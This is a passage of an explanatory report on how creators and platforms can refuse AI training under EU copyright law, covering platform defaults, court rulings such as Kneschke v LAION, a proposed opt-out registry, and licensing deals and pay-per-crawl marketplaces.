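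Cloudflare has since changed its approach twice. In July 2026, Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that from 15 September, new domains would block training crawlers on pages with ads unless the owner changed the setting. Lee's later post replaced this plan. Cloudflare now asks new customers whether they earn money from pages with ads. Those who say yes start with training disallowed, and all others start with no restrictions. A newspaper funded by advertising would therefore start with training disallowed. The illustrator from the constructed examples, whose portfolio has no ads, would start with no restrictions but may object to training just as strongly.

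If a platform sets no default, as with Squarespace, the sites of owners who do nothing stay open to AI training. According to MDC Designs' *Keep AI Crawlers or Search Engine Crawlers Out of Your Squarespace Website*, a web designer's blog post, Squarespace says it leaves the decision to owners because blocking could reduce a site's traffic. Critics quoted in 80 Level's *Website Builder Squarespace Scrapes Your Websites for AI Training* complain that this enrols people by default. Their complaint has merit under an opt-out law, because a platform that sets no default in effect permits training on behalf of customers who do nothing.

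Some platforms have made the choice hard even for owners who look for it. GoodBarber's *Read, cite, train* tells customers of the app builder that their automatically generated file had been admitting every crawler and that they "never had a say", and introduces a settings page to change that. A Shopify user complains that merchants cannot add a training signal without replacing the platform's entire managed file (*Feature request*). jeherve's *Reading Settings* proposed adding an AI option to WordPress, the website software, but the proposal was still awaiting review 22 months later. The newsletter platform beehiiv instead offers a separate switch for each crawler, as described in *How to control which AI crawlers access your content*. This gives writers full control, but they have to keep up with the crawlers' names.

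Even owners who switch on an opt-out rarely write its text themselves. Cloudflare's *robots.txt setting* shows the text that its managed file adds, including a statement that any restrictions are reservations of rights under EU copyright law. In July 2026, Cloudflare added a new preference to the files of customers who had already switched the setting on. The preference is that crawlers only index a page, quote excerpts and link back. Customers who wanted only to refuse training now express this preference too, unless they notice and object.

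### Posts on social networks and forums

People who post on social networks have no robots.txt file of their own. The social network Bluesky proposed letting each user say whether outsiders could use their posts for purposes such as generative AI, a choice that most platforms keep for themselves. Hingle and Knodel recount that some users mistook the proposal for a change in Bluesky's own position on AI training, and a backlash followed.

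Platforms can make that choice because of their terms of service. Users normally keep the copyright in what they post, but by opening an account they give the platform a licence to use it. A platform needs a licence to store posts and show them to others, but many take broader rights than that requires. Reddit's user agreement, for example, makes the licence perpetual and irrevocable and lets Reddit pass the rights on to other companies. Reddit can therefore sell access to a post without asking its author, and the author cannot later withdraw the licence.

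In the prospectus for its 2024 stock market listing, Reddit disclosed data licensing contracts worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years. It announced agreements with Google and OpenAI that year but did not announce that the people who wrote the posts would get a share of the fees. Reddit also disclosed that the U.S. Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was inquiring into its sale of user content for AI training.

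Members of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes the programming forum Stack Overflow, publish under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse an answer if they credit the author and share adaptations on the same terms. The company also sells AI developers convenient access to the collection. When it announced a deal with OpenAI in May 2024, some members deleted or defaced their answers in protest. Moderators restored the posts and suspended some of the accounts.

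The heads of both companies have argued that platforms should have more control over crawlers. In Cloudflare's 2025 press release, Reddit's Steve Huffman said that "any platform on the web should have a say" in who takes its content. Prashanth Chandrasekar of Stack Overflow said that AI developers should compensate community platforms, which could then invest in their communities. Neither statement includes a veto or payment for individual contributors. A platform can refuse crawlers on its users' behalf, which may suit those who object to AI training, but still sell the same posts to an AI developer.

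Meta and LinkedIn train their own models on members' posts, and Europeans can object through forms that are based on data protection law, not copyright. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets a company process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that people's rights do not override, but people can object. Meta postponed its European plans in 2024 at the request of the Irish data protection regulator, and began training on adults' public posts in May 2025. It notified users and linked to an objection form that did not require a reason. The objection covers posts from the user's own account, but Meta may still use a public photo of the user, or a comment about them, that someone else posted.

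A German consumer organisation asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta's training before it began. The court refused in urgent proceedings, finding after a preliminary review that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. It took into account that users could object or make their posts private. The Irish regulator noted that, after it raised concerns, Meta made its objection form easier to use and gave people longer notice. Both treated the chance to object as an important safeguard, which assumes that users read and understand the notification.

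LinkedIn uses members' data for AI training unless they switch off a setting. After British regulators raised concerns in 2024, it suspended this training in the UK. In November 2025, it extended the training to members in the UK, the EU and several other places. Switching the setting off stops future use but does not undo past training.

These objections would do little for the illustrator because they apply to personal data rather than creative works. If a fan posts the illustrator's drawing of a castle, the fan and the platform decide whether that post can be used for AI training, even though the illustrator owns the drawing.

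### Can a default count as the rights holder's choice?

Lawenda writes that it is legally unsettled whether a platform's default counts as the rights holder's decision under the EU opt-out. For it to count, the platform must be able to decide for the site owner, and the site owner for the rights holder. The second condition often fails because site owners do not own what they publish, a point Lawenda takes from Keller (2026), in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies*. For example, a Shoptet shop may show a manufacturer's photographs, and the manufacturer may want chatbots to learn about its products.

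The closest court ruling comes from a German lawsuit over one photograph in LAION's dataset. In December 2025, the Hamburg appeal court held that a picture agency's reservation of rights counted as the photographer's own, because the photographer had used the agency to exploit the pictures commercially, but the photographer still lost (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht*). CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reports that Germany's highest civil court scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026. According to Lawenda, the court had not ruled by October.

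The ruling gives only limited support to the case for defaults. An agency has a contract to license a photographer's pictures, so deciding who may use them is part of its job. A hosting company, by contrast, is paid to keep a website running. The illustrator has not asked it to manage any rights, and it may not know who owns the pictures.

Supporters of defaults can answer that the owner chose the platform and can change the setting. They can also argue that an opt-out law already treats silence as permission, so it would be lopsided to require an informed decision from people who refuse training but not from those who allow it. This argument is strong where the platform has clearly told its customers about the refusal, because someone who knows about it and leaves it in place has at least accepted it. The argument is weaker where the refusal is a line that appeared during a software update.

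Opponents can point out that the EU directive requires rights holders to have "expressly reserved" the use. They can also argue that intermediaries have their own interests. According to Invezz's *Cloudflare shuts the gate on AI crawlers, puts publishers in control* (2025), OpenAI objected that Cloudflare was making itself a "middleman" between content providers and AI developers. OpenAI has an obvious interest in fewer refusals, but Cloudflare can also gain when more sites refuse, because it runs a marketplace where sites can charge crawlers.

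Do Not Track, an earlier web signal, let people ask websites not to track them across the web. Microsoft switched it on by default in Internet Explorer 10 in 2012, and an American advertising industry body responded that companies did not have to honour a preference set by the browser maker. AI developers could make the same argument about Shoptet's line. If courts agreed, the share of listed Czech sites with a valid opt-out would fall below 1%.

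## What must a rights holder do to reserve rights under EU law?

To refuse commercial AI training under EU law, a rights holder must expressly reserve the right to text and data mining (TDM) in a form that a court would accept. Judges disagree about whether an ordinary sentence in a website's terms of use is enough, and no public office receives reservations or confirms that they are valid. The rules come from a 2019 directive, a 2024 regulation and a 2025 code of practice.

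### The directive, the AI Act and the code of practice

The exception in Article 4 of the copyright directive allows text and data mining on condition that the use of the works "has not been expressly reserved by their rightholders in an appropriate manner". For works online, it gives machine-readable means as an example. If a reservation is valid, the exception does not cover the work, so a developer needs a licence to copy it for training in the EU.

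Rights holders cannot opt out of the separate exception in Article 3 for research organisations and cultural institutions. A university with lawful access to the illustrator's portfolio could mine the pictures for a research project even if the illustrator had reserved every right.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, requires companies that offer general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Under Article 53(1)(c), the policy must in particular provide for identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4(3) of the directive. According to recital 106, which is explanatory and not binding, this duty applies wherever the training took place, so that no company gains an advantage by training under looser rules abroad. The Act does not define a valid reservation, which remains a question for the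 directive and the courts.

The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. In Measure 1.3, signatories promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt. They also promise to respect other machine-readable protocols if a recognised standards body has adopted them, or if they are technically workable, widely used by rights holders and generally agreed in EU-level talks. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

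Measure 1.3 covers crawlers that a signatory runs itself or has someone else run on its behalf. A company that downloads an existing dataset is not crawling, so the measure does not clearly apply to a page that Common Crawl archived years ago, but the company's wider duty under the AI Act still applies.

The European Commission consulted on seven candidates in 2025 and 2026 to decide which other protocols signatories should respect. *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We ?*, a summary by the picture agencies' trade association CEPIC, reports strong disagreement. The Commission wants to publish a list of accepted protocols but had apparently not settled it by September 2026, when Wham (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, was still urging it not to mandate mechanisms he considered ineffective. Until it does, robots.txt is the only signal the code specifically requires signatories to follow. This works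 for the newspaper group from the constructed examples, but not for the illustrator, who cannot edit the file.

### The steps of a valid reservation

The directive's condition is a single sentence, but meeting it takes several steps.

1. Learn that the rule exists, because silence permits TDM.

2. Hold the right, or act for whoever does. The novelist's publisher controls the rights by contract, so a notice on the novelist's own blog may have no legal effect. The radio archive cannot reserve a musician's rights in a 1987 session unless the musician transferred them or authorised the archive to act.

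3. Choose a form. The options include robots.txt, TDMRep, metadata inside a file and a sentence in the terms of use. No EU court ruling yet says which of them are enough.

4. Put the reservation where a developer's software will find it. This is hardest for anyone whose works appear mainly on other people's sites. Even a collective management organisation that reserves rights for all its members on its own website has to explain which works it means and where they are, because the works are elsewhere.

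5. Repeat it for other copies. Article 4(3) refers to reserving the use of a work, not of one copy, so a rights holder can argue that one clear reservation covers the work everywhere. A developer can answer that nobody could have detected a reservation on a different website. The safe course is to mark every copy, which is impossible for a picture that strangers have reposted.

6. Keep proof of the date. A reservation made in 2026 does not make copying in 2021 unlawful, so in a dispute the rights holder has to show what the site said when the crawler came. Web archives can help. Common Crawl keeps old copies of robots.txt files, which is how Lawenda dated the Shoptet update.

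The newspaper group can complete all six steps with its existing staff. The illustrator can easily complete the first two and might add metadata to new pictures, but depends on the hosting company for most other forms of reservation. The radio archive cannot get past the second step for much of its collection, even with better technology.

### Whether a sentence is machine-readable

Almost anyone can write "I do not allow AI training" next to a picture. If such a sentence counts as machine-readable, rights holders can reserve their rights without technical skill. Otherwise, many people who have clearly objected have not reserved their rights.

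The directive supports both sides. Its recital 18 says that only machine-readable means are appropriate for works online, but it includes among those means a website's terms and conditions, which are normally written for people. EU countries then worded the exception differently in their own laws.

| Text | What it says about works online |
|---|---|
| Directive, Article 4(3) | The manner must be appropriate, for example machine-readable |
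| Directive, recital 18 | Only machine-readable means are appropriate, including metadata and terms and conditions |
| German Copyright Act, section 44b | A reservation is effective only in machine-readable form |
| French decree of 2022 | Any means will do, including metadata and a website's terms of use |
| Dutch Copyright Act, Article 15o | Close to the wording of Article 4(3) |

French photographers who rely on terms of use can therefore cite a national rule that mentions such terms, whereas German photographers must first persuade a court that a machine can read theirs.

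A reservation in robots.txt is machine-readable but can still fail. In October 2024, an Amsterdam court heard a claim by Dutch news publishers against HowardsHome, a company that monitors news sites for business clients. The publishers relied on robots.txt files that excluded several AI crawlers by name. HowardsHome's crawler was not among them, and the court held that the publishers had not reserved their rights against the company.

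This was a first-instance ruling about news monitoring, not AI training. But if other courts follow it, a list of crawler names will reserve rights only against the companies that run those crawlers. Many publishers in IPTC's survey block Common Crawl's crawler but not DeepSeek's, so their robots.txt files would not reserve rights against DeepSeek. A rule that excludes every crawler would avoid this problem but would also remove the site from search results. A signal that names a purpose, such as the training opt-out that Google and others have promised to support, would help if courts treat it as a general reservation.

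### Kneschke v LAION

In the main case on plain-language reservations, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION in Germany for downloading his picture from a stock agency in 2021. The picture is in LAION's dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). LAION downloaded it to check whether it matched its caption, although the agency's terms of use prohibited scraping.

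According to SAA, a federation of European audiovisual authors' societies, LAION argued that a prohibition stated only in the terms of use was not machine-readable. In September 2024, the Hamburg regional court dismissed the claim without having to decide this point, because it found that LAION could rely on the research exception regardless of what commercial companies later did with the dataset.

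The judges nevertheless said they were inclined to accept reservations written in plain language. They thought it would be contradictory to let developers build models that understand text under the TDM exception without expecting them to use such models to read reservations. These remarks did not affect the result or bind other courts.

In December 2025, Kneschke lost again on appeal. The appeal court agreed that the research exception applied and added that LAION could also rely on the general exception. It accepted that the agency's reservation counted as Kneschke's own, but found it was not machine-readable by 2021 standards. Kneschke had not shown that software available then could reliably detect such a sentence and act on it.

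Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code* contrasts the Hamburg court's view of a reservation as a declaration to people with the Amsterdam court's view of it as an instruction to machines. The appeal ruling narrows this difference because its test depends on what machines could do at the time of copying. A court could therefore accept the same sentence for copying done in 2026, when language models routinely read contracts.

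But a test that changes with technology is difficult for an individual to use. The illustrator cannot know whether crawlers can interpret a notice when she writes it, and may later need an expert to testify about what software could do in a particular year. The newspaper group can avoid this problem by also adding a conventional signal.

Developers have a reasonable objection to plain language too. A crawler that visits billions of pages would have to find each site's terms, often on a different page, and interpret sentences that may be vague. "For personal use only" might or might not be a reservation against TDM. Most of the images that Lee and colleagues traced to large sites were covered by terms that prohibit scraping but seldom mention AI. Accepting all such terms would reserve a large part of the web, whether or not the photographers object.

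A possible compromise is to accept a reservation written in plain language only when it is short, explicit and placed beside the work. An illustrator would then only have to write one clear sentence, and developers, who have the software to read it, would be responsible for doing so. No court has yet adopted that rule.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026 (dpa-AFX, *Streit um KI-Datensatz*, 2026). The court will announce its decision on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish. The decision may not settle what "machine-readable" means, because the judges could dismiss the claim under the research exception alone or refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

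### The Advocate General's opinion in Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice could explain the exception in a case already before it. A Hungarian publisher of free news websites, Like Company, is suing Google over its chatbot Gemini. According to Rijo (2026), *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, the publisher's main example is Gemini's summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Most of the case is therefore about Gemini's answers to users, but the Hungarian court also asked the Court of Justice about training.

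In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Szpunar calls the training questions hypothetical. He cites the lack of evidence that Google trained its models on these articles. He also points out that Like Company is relying on a special right of press publishers that covers only the online use of their publications, and in his view training is not an online use.

His view that the TDM exception generally covers training therefore deserves less weight than the rest of the opinion. He warns that on the hypothetical questions he will "sometimes express a provisional view only" and may refine it in later cases. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), notes that an Advocate General's advice does not bind the judges, who have only begun deliberating.

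In November 2025, a Munich court read the exception more narrowly when it ruled for GEMA, the German music authors' society, against OpenAI. The court held that the exception covers copying to prepare training data but not song lyrics that a model has memorised and can reproduce. On that view, a songwriter may have a claim over memorised lyrics even without reserving rights.

For people who want to refuse, the most useful part of Szpunar's opinion is its list of forms a reservation can take. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he accepts robots.txt as a common means and mentions Google-Extended, Google's training label. He also thinks a reservation in terms of use can be enough if current crawlers reliably interpret it. This resembles the Hamburg appeal court's test and has the same difficulty, because rights holders cannot easily find out what crawlers can interpret. Szpunar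 considers uniform standards the ideal solution.

The exception also requires the developer to have lawful access to the work, whether or not the rights holder has reserved rights. Szpunar says this excludes obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries. This rule would greatly help the novelist, whose ten books all circulate as pirate copies, because a developer who took them from a pirate site could not defend itself by saying that the publisher had failed to opt out. It is less help to the illustrator, whose drawings appear without permission on ordinary forums that do not look illegal.

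Szpunar also finds that training under the TDM exception passes the three-step test, a general limit on copyright exceptions in EU and international law. Under the test, an exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of works and must not unreasonably prejudice the rights holder's legitimate interests.

Some of Szpunar's own premises make this a close question. He accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. He also says that negotiating individual licences would involve considerable transaction costs. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) lists these premises and where they appear in the opinion.

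The opt-out matters most for the second and third steps of the test. If a rights holder can reserve the work and then sell a licence, the exception still leaves a market for licences. But this depends on the reservation being practical. The newspaper group can reserve its articles and negotiate, while the illustrator has no equivalent way to stop losing the same kind of revenue. A future claimant could argue that the exception fails the test for works whose owners could not realistically opt out. Developers would reply that the law must judge an exception as a whole and that they cannot tell which owners had difficulty opting out.

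Szpunar's factual premises are not well documented either. Schrepel counted 34 statements about the market in the opinion, including one that publishers have a strong bargaining position, and found that 18 of the 34 cited no source.

The opinion also offers little help in finding out whether a developer respected a reservation. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar refers on this point to the summary of training data that the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish. A summary might show that a developer used a large newspaper's website, but it is unlikely to list one illustrator's pictures.

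### A registry that recognises the work

In July 2026, the European Commission published a feasibility study on a registry of reservations. The researchers reviewed existing material, interviewed and surveyed interested parties, and held a workshop. They found that current opt-out mechanisms were "frequently fragmented, unevenly implemented and, in many cases, insufficiently effective in practice", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*. They also found that AI developers receive contradictory signals.

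The proposed registry would identify works by their content instead of their location, using the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an international standard since 2024. A program calculates an ISCC fingerprint from the file itself, so the fingerprint does not disappear when someone renames the file or removes its metadata. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry*, a blog post on the study, explains that the code has five layers. Four describe the file's metadata, its visible or audible content, its raw data and its meaning, and the fifth checks that the file is intact. The content layer changes little when a picture is compressed, cropped or converted to another format, so the system can still recognise it.

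To reserve rights, the rights holder would calculate the work's fingerprint, create a record in the registry and declare the opt-out there. Before training, a developer would calculate fingerprints for the files it had collected and check the registry for matching reservations. If the illustrator registered a drawing, a fan's copy on a forum would match the record even though the forum's robots.txt allowed every crawler. The illustrator could change the reservation later without contacting the forum.

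The developer must download a file before calculating its fingerprint, so this check can keep a drawing out of training but cannot prevent the download. The study therefore describes a second check, in which developers would consult a list of excluded websites before crawling. That check works much like robots.txt and has the same weakness for people without their own site.

Wolters Kluwer's post calls the potential of fingerprinting "unmatched", though it says a registry would complement other signals, not replace them. The study refers to "near-identical copies", so a short passage from a novel or a fan's redrawing of a character might not match.

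The direct cost to an individual could be low because free ISCC software exists. One version runs in a web browser, so the illustrator would not have to upload the drawings to anyone else's server. The study also contains indicative cost scenarios for the registry. Developers told the researchers that checks must be automatic and must not cause delays or excessive costs, since a large dataset would require billions of checks.

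Time is a bigger burden for small rights holders. Publishers and collective management organisations could import records in bulk through a software connection, while others could fill in forms by hand. If each form took three minutes, the illustrator would need 20 hours to register 400 drawings. The novelist's publisher could register ten books in half an hour, or include them in a bulk import. The radio archive could use software to fingerprint its 6,000 hours of recordings, but it would still have to say whose rights it was reserving.

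The registry would not decide who owns a work. This makes registration easier for people without formal proof of title, but someone could also register another person's work by mistake or in bad faith. The study considers procedures for resolving such disputes, but an individual rights holder would have to notice the false entry and use them.

The study proposes starting with a pilot of a central search tool linked to industry or national bodies that handle registrations, according to *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, 2026). This design could work well for members of an established collecting society, which might register their works for them. People in fields without such a body would need a separate, open way to register. The Commission has not yet decided whether to go ahead.

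Even with a complete registry, individuals would have to learn that it exists, register each new work and keep their records up to date. They would no longer need to mark every copy, which is the hardest task for the illustrator, and a dated entry could serve as proof of when they made the reservation. The registry's legal value would still depend on whether courts or lawmakers required developers to check it.

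### Arguments about keeping the opt-out

Even with a better registry, rights holders would still have the burden of reserving their rights, and critics of Article 4 object to that burden. Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar in Amsterdam, sets out five problems in Wolters Kluwer's *The TDM Opt-Out in the EU*. The first is that Article 4 was not in the Commission's original proposal and was added to the directive late, before today's generative models existed, so lawmakers never assessed whether it would pay authors fairly for AI training.

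His first objection is that a reservation leaves both sides worse off. The developer cannot use the work, and the author receives nothing because Article 4 provides no payment. He acknowledges that a licence can change this, but he expects developers to negotiate with owners of large catalogues, because one agreement then yields many works. His second objection is therefore that the opt-out would favour large companies over small producers and small collecting societies. This is his strongest objection, because it follows from the cost of negotiating and would remain even if every reservation worked.

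The third concerns bias. Senftleben expects models to neglect smaller languages and cultures if developers train only on unreserved works and the catalogues they license. His fourth is that effective reservations require detailed information about who owns which works and where those works are, which gives technology companies even more data about the market. The ISCC registry might reduce this problem by letting developers look up fingerprints without a full description of each work, but its records could also contain extensive metadata.

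Senftleben's last objection is that different opt-outs in different countries could force developers to train a separate model for each territory, which would use more energy. This is the weakest of his five objections because it assumes that many countries will copy the EU's rule and apply it strictly, and because a developer could avoid the extra training by excluding any work reserved in any country. Senftleben would replace the opt-out with a levy that pays authors through collecting societies.

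Nicola Lucchi reached a partly similar conclusion in *Generative AI and Copyright*, a 2025 study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. Lucchi argues that the text and data mining exceptions do not fit the way developers train generative models, and calls for harmonised opt-out mechanisms, more transparency and fair licensing. Lucchi thus treats a common technical standard as necessary but not sufficient.

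The European Parliament adopted a report on copyright and generative AI in March 2026. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU JURI Generative AI Copyright Report 2026*, the committee responsible for the report found widespread violations, including developers ignoring opt-outs. The report does not change the law, because only the Commission can propose EU legislation.

The technology industry wants to keep the exception and prefers international standards to an EU list of required mechanisms. Wham makes this case for the Disruptive Competition Project, which belongs to the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body funded by members including Amazon, Google and Meta. He warns that requiring ineffective mechanisms would make AI development in Europe harder and more expensive. These companies would pay for compliance, so they have an interest in fewer requirements. But a common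 standard might also help rights holders, because a developer that had to check seven incompatible protocols could easily miss a reservation.

Support for a broad exception also comes from outside the industry. Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations, told the Commission that text and data mining finds patterns and correlations to produce new knowledge and does not copy works for people to enjoy. Bonadio (2026) argues in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* that training encodes statistical patterns and is not in itself reproduction, and adds that Article 4 permits any temporary copies it involves unless there is a valid opt-out.

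These arguments support the exception better than they support the opt-out's present design. The knowledge that TDM produces is a reason to allow it when nobody objects, but it does not justify rejecting an illustrator's plainly worded objection because it was in the wrong format. Senftleben's objections show that the opt-out does little for small rights holders, but they do not prove that another system would pay them more.

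In December 2024, the British government proposed a similar rule, a TDM exception with a reservation of rights, and considered a "do not train" registry as one of the tools. According to Pinsent Masons, respondents objected that opting out would heavily burden individuals and small businesses and would be impossible across many platforms and copies. The government worried that existing systems lacked standardisation, accessibility and detail. It shelved the plan to gather more evidence and will not change copyright law until it is confident that a reform would work.

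In the online survey described in the government's progress statement of December 2025, 88% of respondents wanted developers to need a licence in every case, and 3% chose the government's option. People with a strong interest in copyright were more likely to respond, so these percentages do not measure public opinion. But the practical objections to the plan do not depend on them, and match what artists and their hosting services reported in the studies described earlier.

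In Australia, the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, also raised the idea of a TDM exception in August 2025, and creators' groups objected. In October 2025, the government ruled out the exception and asked an expert group to consider a paid collective licensing scheme for AI training, with voluntary licensing as the alternative. The group was also to examine a small claims forum, where rights holders could bring low-value copyright cases more cheaply.

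## Who gets a licensing deal?

AI developers mostly sign licensing deals with large publishers, image libraries and platforms. Automated marketplaces could in theory let small sites sell to these developers too. So far there is little evidence that small sites earn much from them, and the known payments are for the use of content in AI answers, not for training.

### What a licence contains

A licence sets out what material the developer may use, for how many years, at what price, and whether anyone else may license it too. In May 2024, News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal and The Times, licensed its journalism and archive to OpenAI for more than $250 million over five years. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists the payment as a mix of cash and credits. It also lists a July 2025 deal in which the music library SourceAudio licensed pre-cleared songs for $10 million to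 buyers including ElevenLabs, an AI audio company. Tobitt reports in *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026) that News Corp signed a second deal in 2026, with Meta, worth up to $50 million a year.

Large news deals usually have a flat fee, so the publisher earns the same whether the developer trains one model on the archive or ten. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) found no sign in the contracts' public terms that payments rise with retraining or the buyer's revenue. A few newer deals work differently. Reach, which publishes the Daily Mirror, agreed to usage-based payments from Amazon for the Nova model and Alexa assistant.

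Publishers can also ask for credit and links. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* notes that some deals require OpenAI to link directly to the publisher's pages when ChatGPT draws on them. Courtney Radsch's *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (Brookings, 2026) reports that publishers with deals at first received noticeably more clicks from AI services than publishers without them. By the end of 2025 that advantage had almost disappeared, and click-through rates overall had fallen about six-fold.

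Some deals with AI companies do not include a licence to train. Rob Kelly, who keeps a list of 99 content deals, says in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training. By September 2026, training was the emphasis in only 40–50% of deals, and more of the money was going to content that a model looks up while answering a question. Radsch objects to pricing the two uses separately, because a model can use an article it looks up only if it has already learned to write by training on other articles. A publisher that sells only lookup rights may in effect be providing training material for free.

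### Who the known sellers are

Jia and colleagues collected 73 publicly known data deals. News made up 26 of them, images 16, academic work 15 and material posted by users 14. OpenAI was the buyer in 24. Only 16 of the 73 deals had a public price. These totaled $677.3 million, of which News Corp's contract with OpenAI would be more than a third.

Evidence on sellers' size, country and language is patchier, because that count is only by type and buyer. *Platforms and Publishers*, a tracker of news deals, had confirmed 100 deals by February 2025 and linked them to 704 news brands. That average of seven brands per deal suggests that most of the sellers were groups with many titles. Madhav Chinnappa, who worked at Google for over a decade, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher, while Google signs a handful more. The sellers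 outside the English-speaking world fit that description: Axel Springer in Germany, Prisa in Spain, Le Monde in France and Folha in Brazil.

Radsch describes local newspapers, indigenous media, publishers in languages other than English and individual creators as "effectively absent" from the market. This goes too far for large publishers in widely spoken languages, such as Le Monde and Folha, but is more convincing for publishers in smaller languages. No Danish news organisation has a deal with OpenAI, although language may not be the reason. Danish publishers negotiate through one body, whose chief executive says OpenAI refuses to pay. Language is less of an obstacle when an intermediary signs up rights holders. Factiva, a business database owned by News Corp's Dow Jones, reports licences with nearly 4,000 sources in 29 languages, though the sources are licensing their work to a database,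 not to a chatbot maker.

Trackers probably miss small deals more often than large ones, since a publicly traded company has reasons to announce a contract and a specialist archive may have none. A tracker can therefore show that large sellers dominate the announced deals without proving that small ones have sold nothing. Secrecy also gives the buyer an advantage. OpenAI knows what it paid in two dozen negotiations, while a publisher negotiating its first deal has only a few published prices to go by.

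### When a deal is worth its cost

Some of the costs of a deal are much the same whether it covers a thousand pages or a million. Lawyers have to read the contract, someone has to check who owns the work, and engineers have to arrange delivery. A deal is worth making only if:

number of items × value per item > buyer's costs + seller's costs

The value per item here is the most the developer would pay for it minus the least the rights holder would accept. If this value is $0.01 per page and the two sides' costs total $5,000, dividing the costs by the value gives a threshold of 500,000 pages. If software reduced the costs to $5, the threshold would fall to 500 pages.

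The table applies both thresholds to the four constructed examples, assuming 2 million article pages for the newspaper group, 30 pages of transcript per hour of radio, 300 pages per novel and one page per drawing.

| Constructed example | Pages | Value at $0.01 a page | Covers $5,000 in costs | Covers $5 in costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National newspaper group | 2,000,000 | $20,000 | Yes | Yes |
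| Community radio archive | 180,000 | $1,800 | No | Yes |
| Novelist | 3,000 | $30 | No | Yes |
| Illustrator | 400 | $4 | No | No |

The prices are invented, and real ones vary widely. In 2024, HarperCollins agreed to license selected non-fiction books to an AI company for $5,000 each, or about $17 a page for a 300-page book. At that price, licensing the novelist's ten books would justify the cost of a lawyer.

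Whether a rights holder gets a deal depends largely on what the developer could get without one. A developer has little reason to pay for a page, however well written, if the page is already in Common Crawl's archive and the developer expects to win on fair use. Resellers also undercut the owner. In *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (2026), Pachal cites an estimate that data brokers have built a $1 billion business from scraped content, with very little of the money reaching the newsrooms that produced it.

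Developers may also pay to avoid being sued. Jia and colleagues mark four of the 73 deals they list as linked to litigation, and Radsch observes that direct deals tend to go to the publishers most able to sue. The illustrator cannot credibly threaten to sue, so any offer she received would include nothing for avoiding a lawsuit.

The formula also treats costs as fixed, but the radio archive's costs rise with each hour of recordings it adds. At the prices in the table, an hour of recordings is worth $0.30. If a volunteer needs ten minutes to find out which musicians played in that hour, the search costs more than the recording would bring in. Adding more hours then increases the loss, and automated payment doesn't reduce the cost of the search.

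### Pay per crawl and content marketplaces

In July 2025, Cloudflare, which can stop crawlers before they reach a page, launched an automated system for selling them access. Under the system described in Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025), a site owner sets one price per request for the whole site and chooses whether to let each crawler in free, charge it or block it. The company that runs the crawler registers with Cloudflare and signs each request with a cryptographic key, so nobody else can run up a bill in its name.

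When the crawler requests a page, Cloudflare returns error code 402, "Payment Required", and the price. The crawler can then repeat the request and agree to pay. It can also state a maximum price in its first request, and Cloudflare serves the page immediately if the owner's price is no higher. Cloudflare records each sale, bills the crawler's operator and pays the site. Cloudflare doesn't serve the page if the operator has no billing account, so for most crawlers "charge" has the same effect as "block".

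Content marketplaces are similar but operate separately from the network. TollBit's *Monetize AI companies that scrape your website for free* describes a service where site owners set their rates and the marketplace sends AI bots to a paywall, where the bots' operators can sign up to buy access. TollBit says setup is free and should take less than half an hour. It pays sites monthly for the previous month's transactions.

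These systems do reduce the seller's costs. For a site that already uses Cloudflare, charging crawlers is "a setting rather than an integration", according to a guide summarised in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026). But the price can be as low as Cloudflare's minimum of $0.001 a page, at which a million fetches would earn $1,000 before Cloudflare takes its undisclosed share. At that price, a site needs 5,000 paid fetches to recover $5 in costs, which would take 13 complete crawls of the illustrator's 400 pages. A crawler that has stored a page does not have to pay for it again.

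The bigger difficulty is finding a buyer. As of November 2026, Cloudflare's pay per crawl was still in closed beta, 16 months after its launch, and Cloudflare had not named any crawler that pays through it. TollBit, by its own count, sent bots to its paywall more than 2.6 billion times in the first half of 2026, but that count does not show how often anyone paid. Microsoft runs a pay-per-use marketplace that has customers, but the first members Digiday names are the Associated Press, People Inc. and USA Today Co., all of which could have negotiated for themselves.

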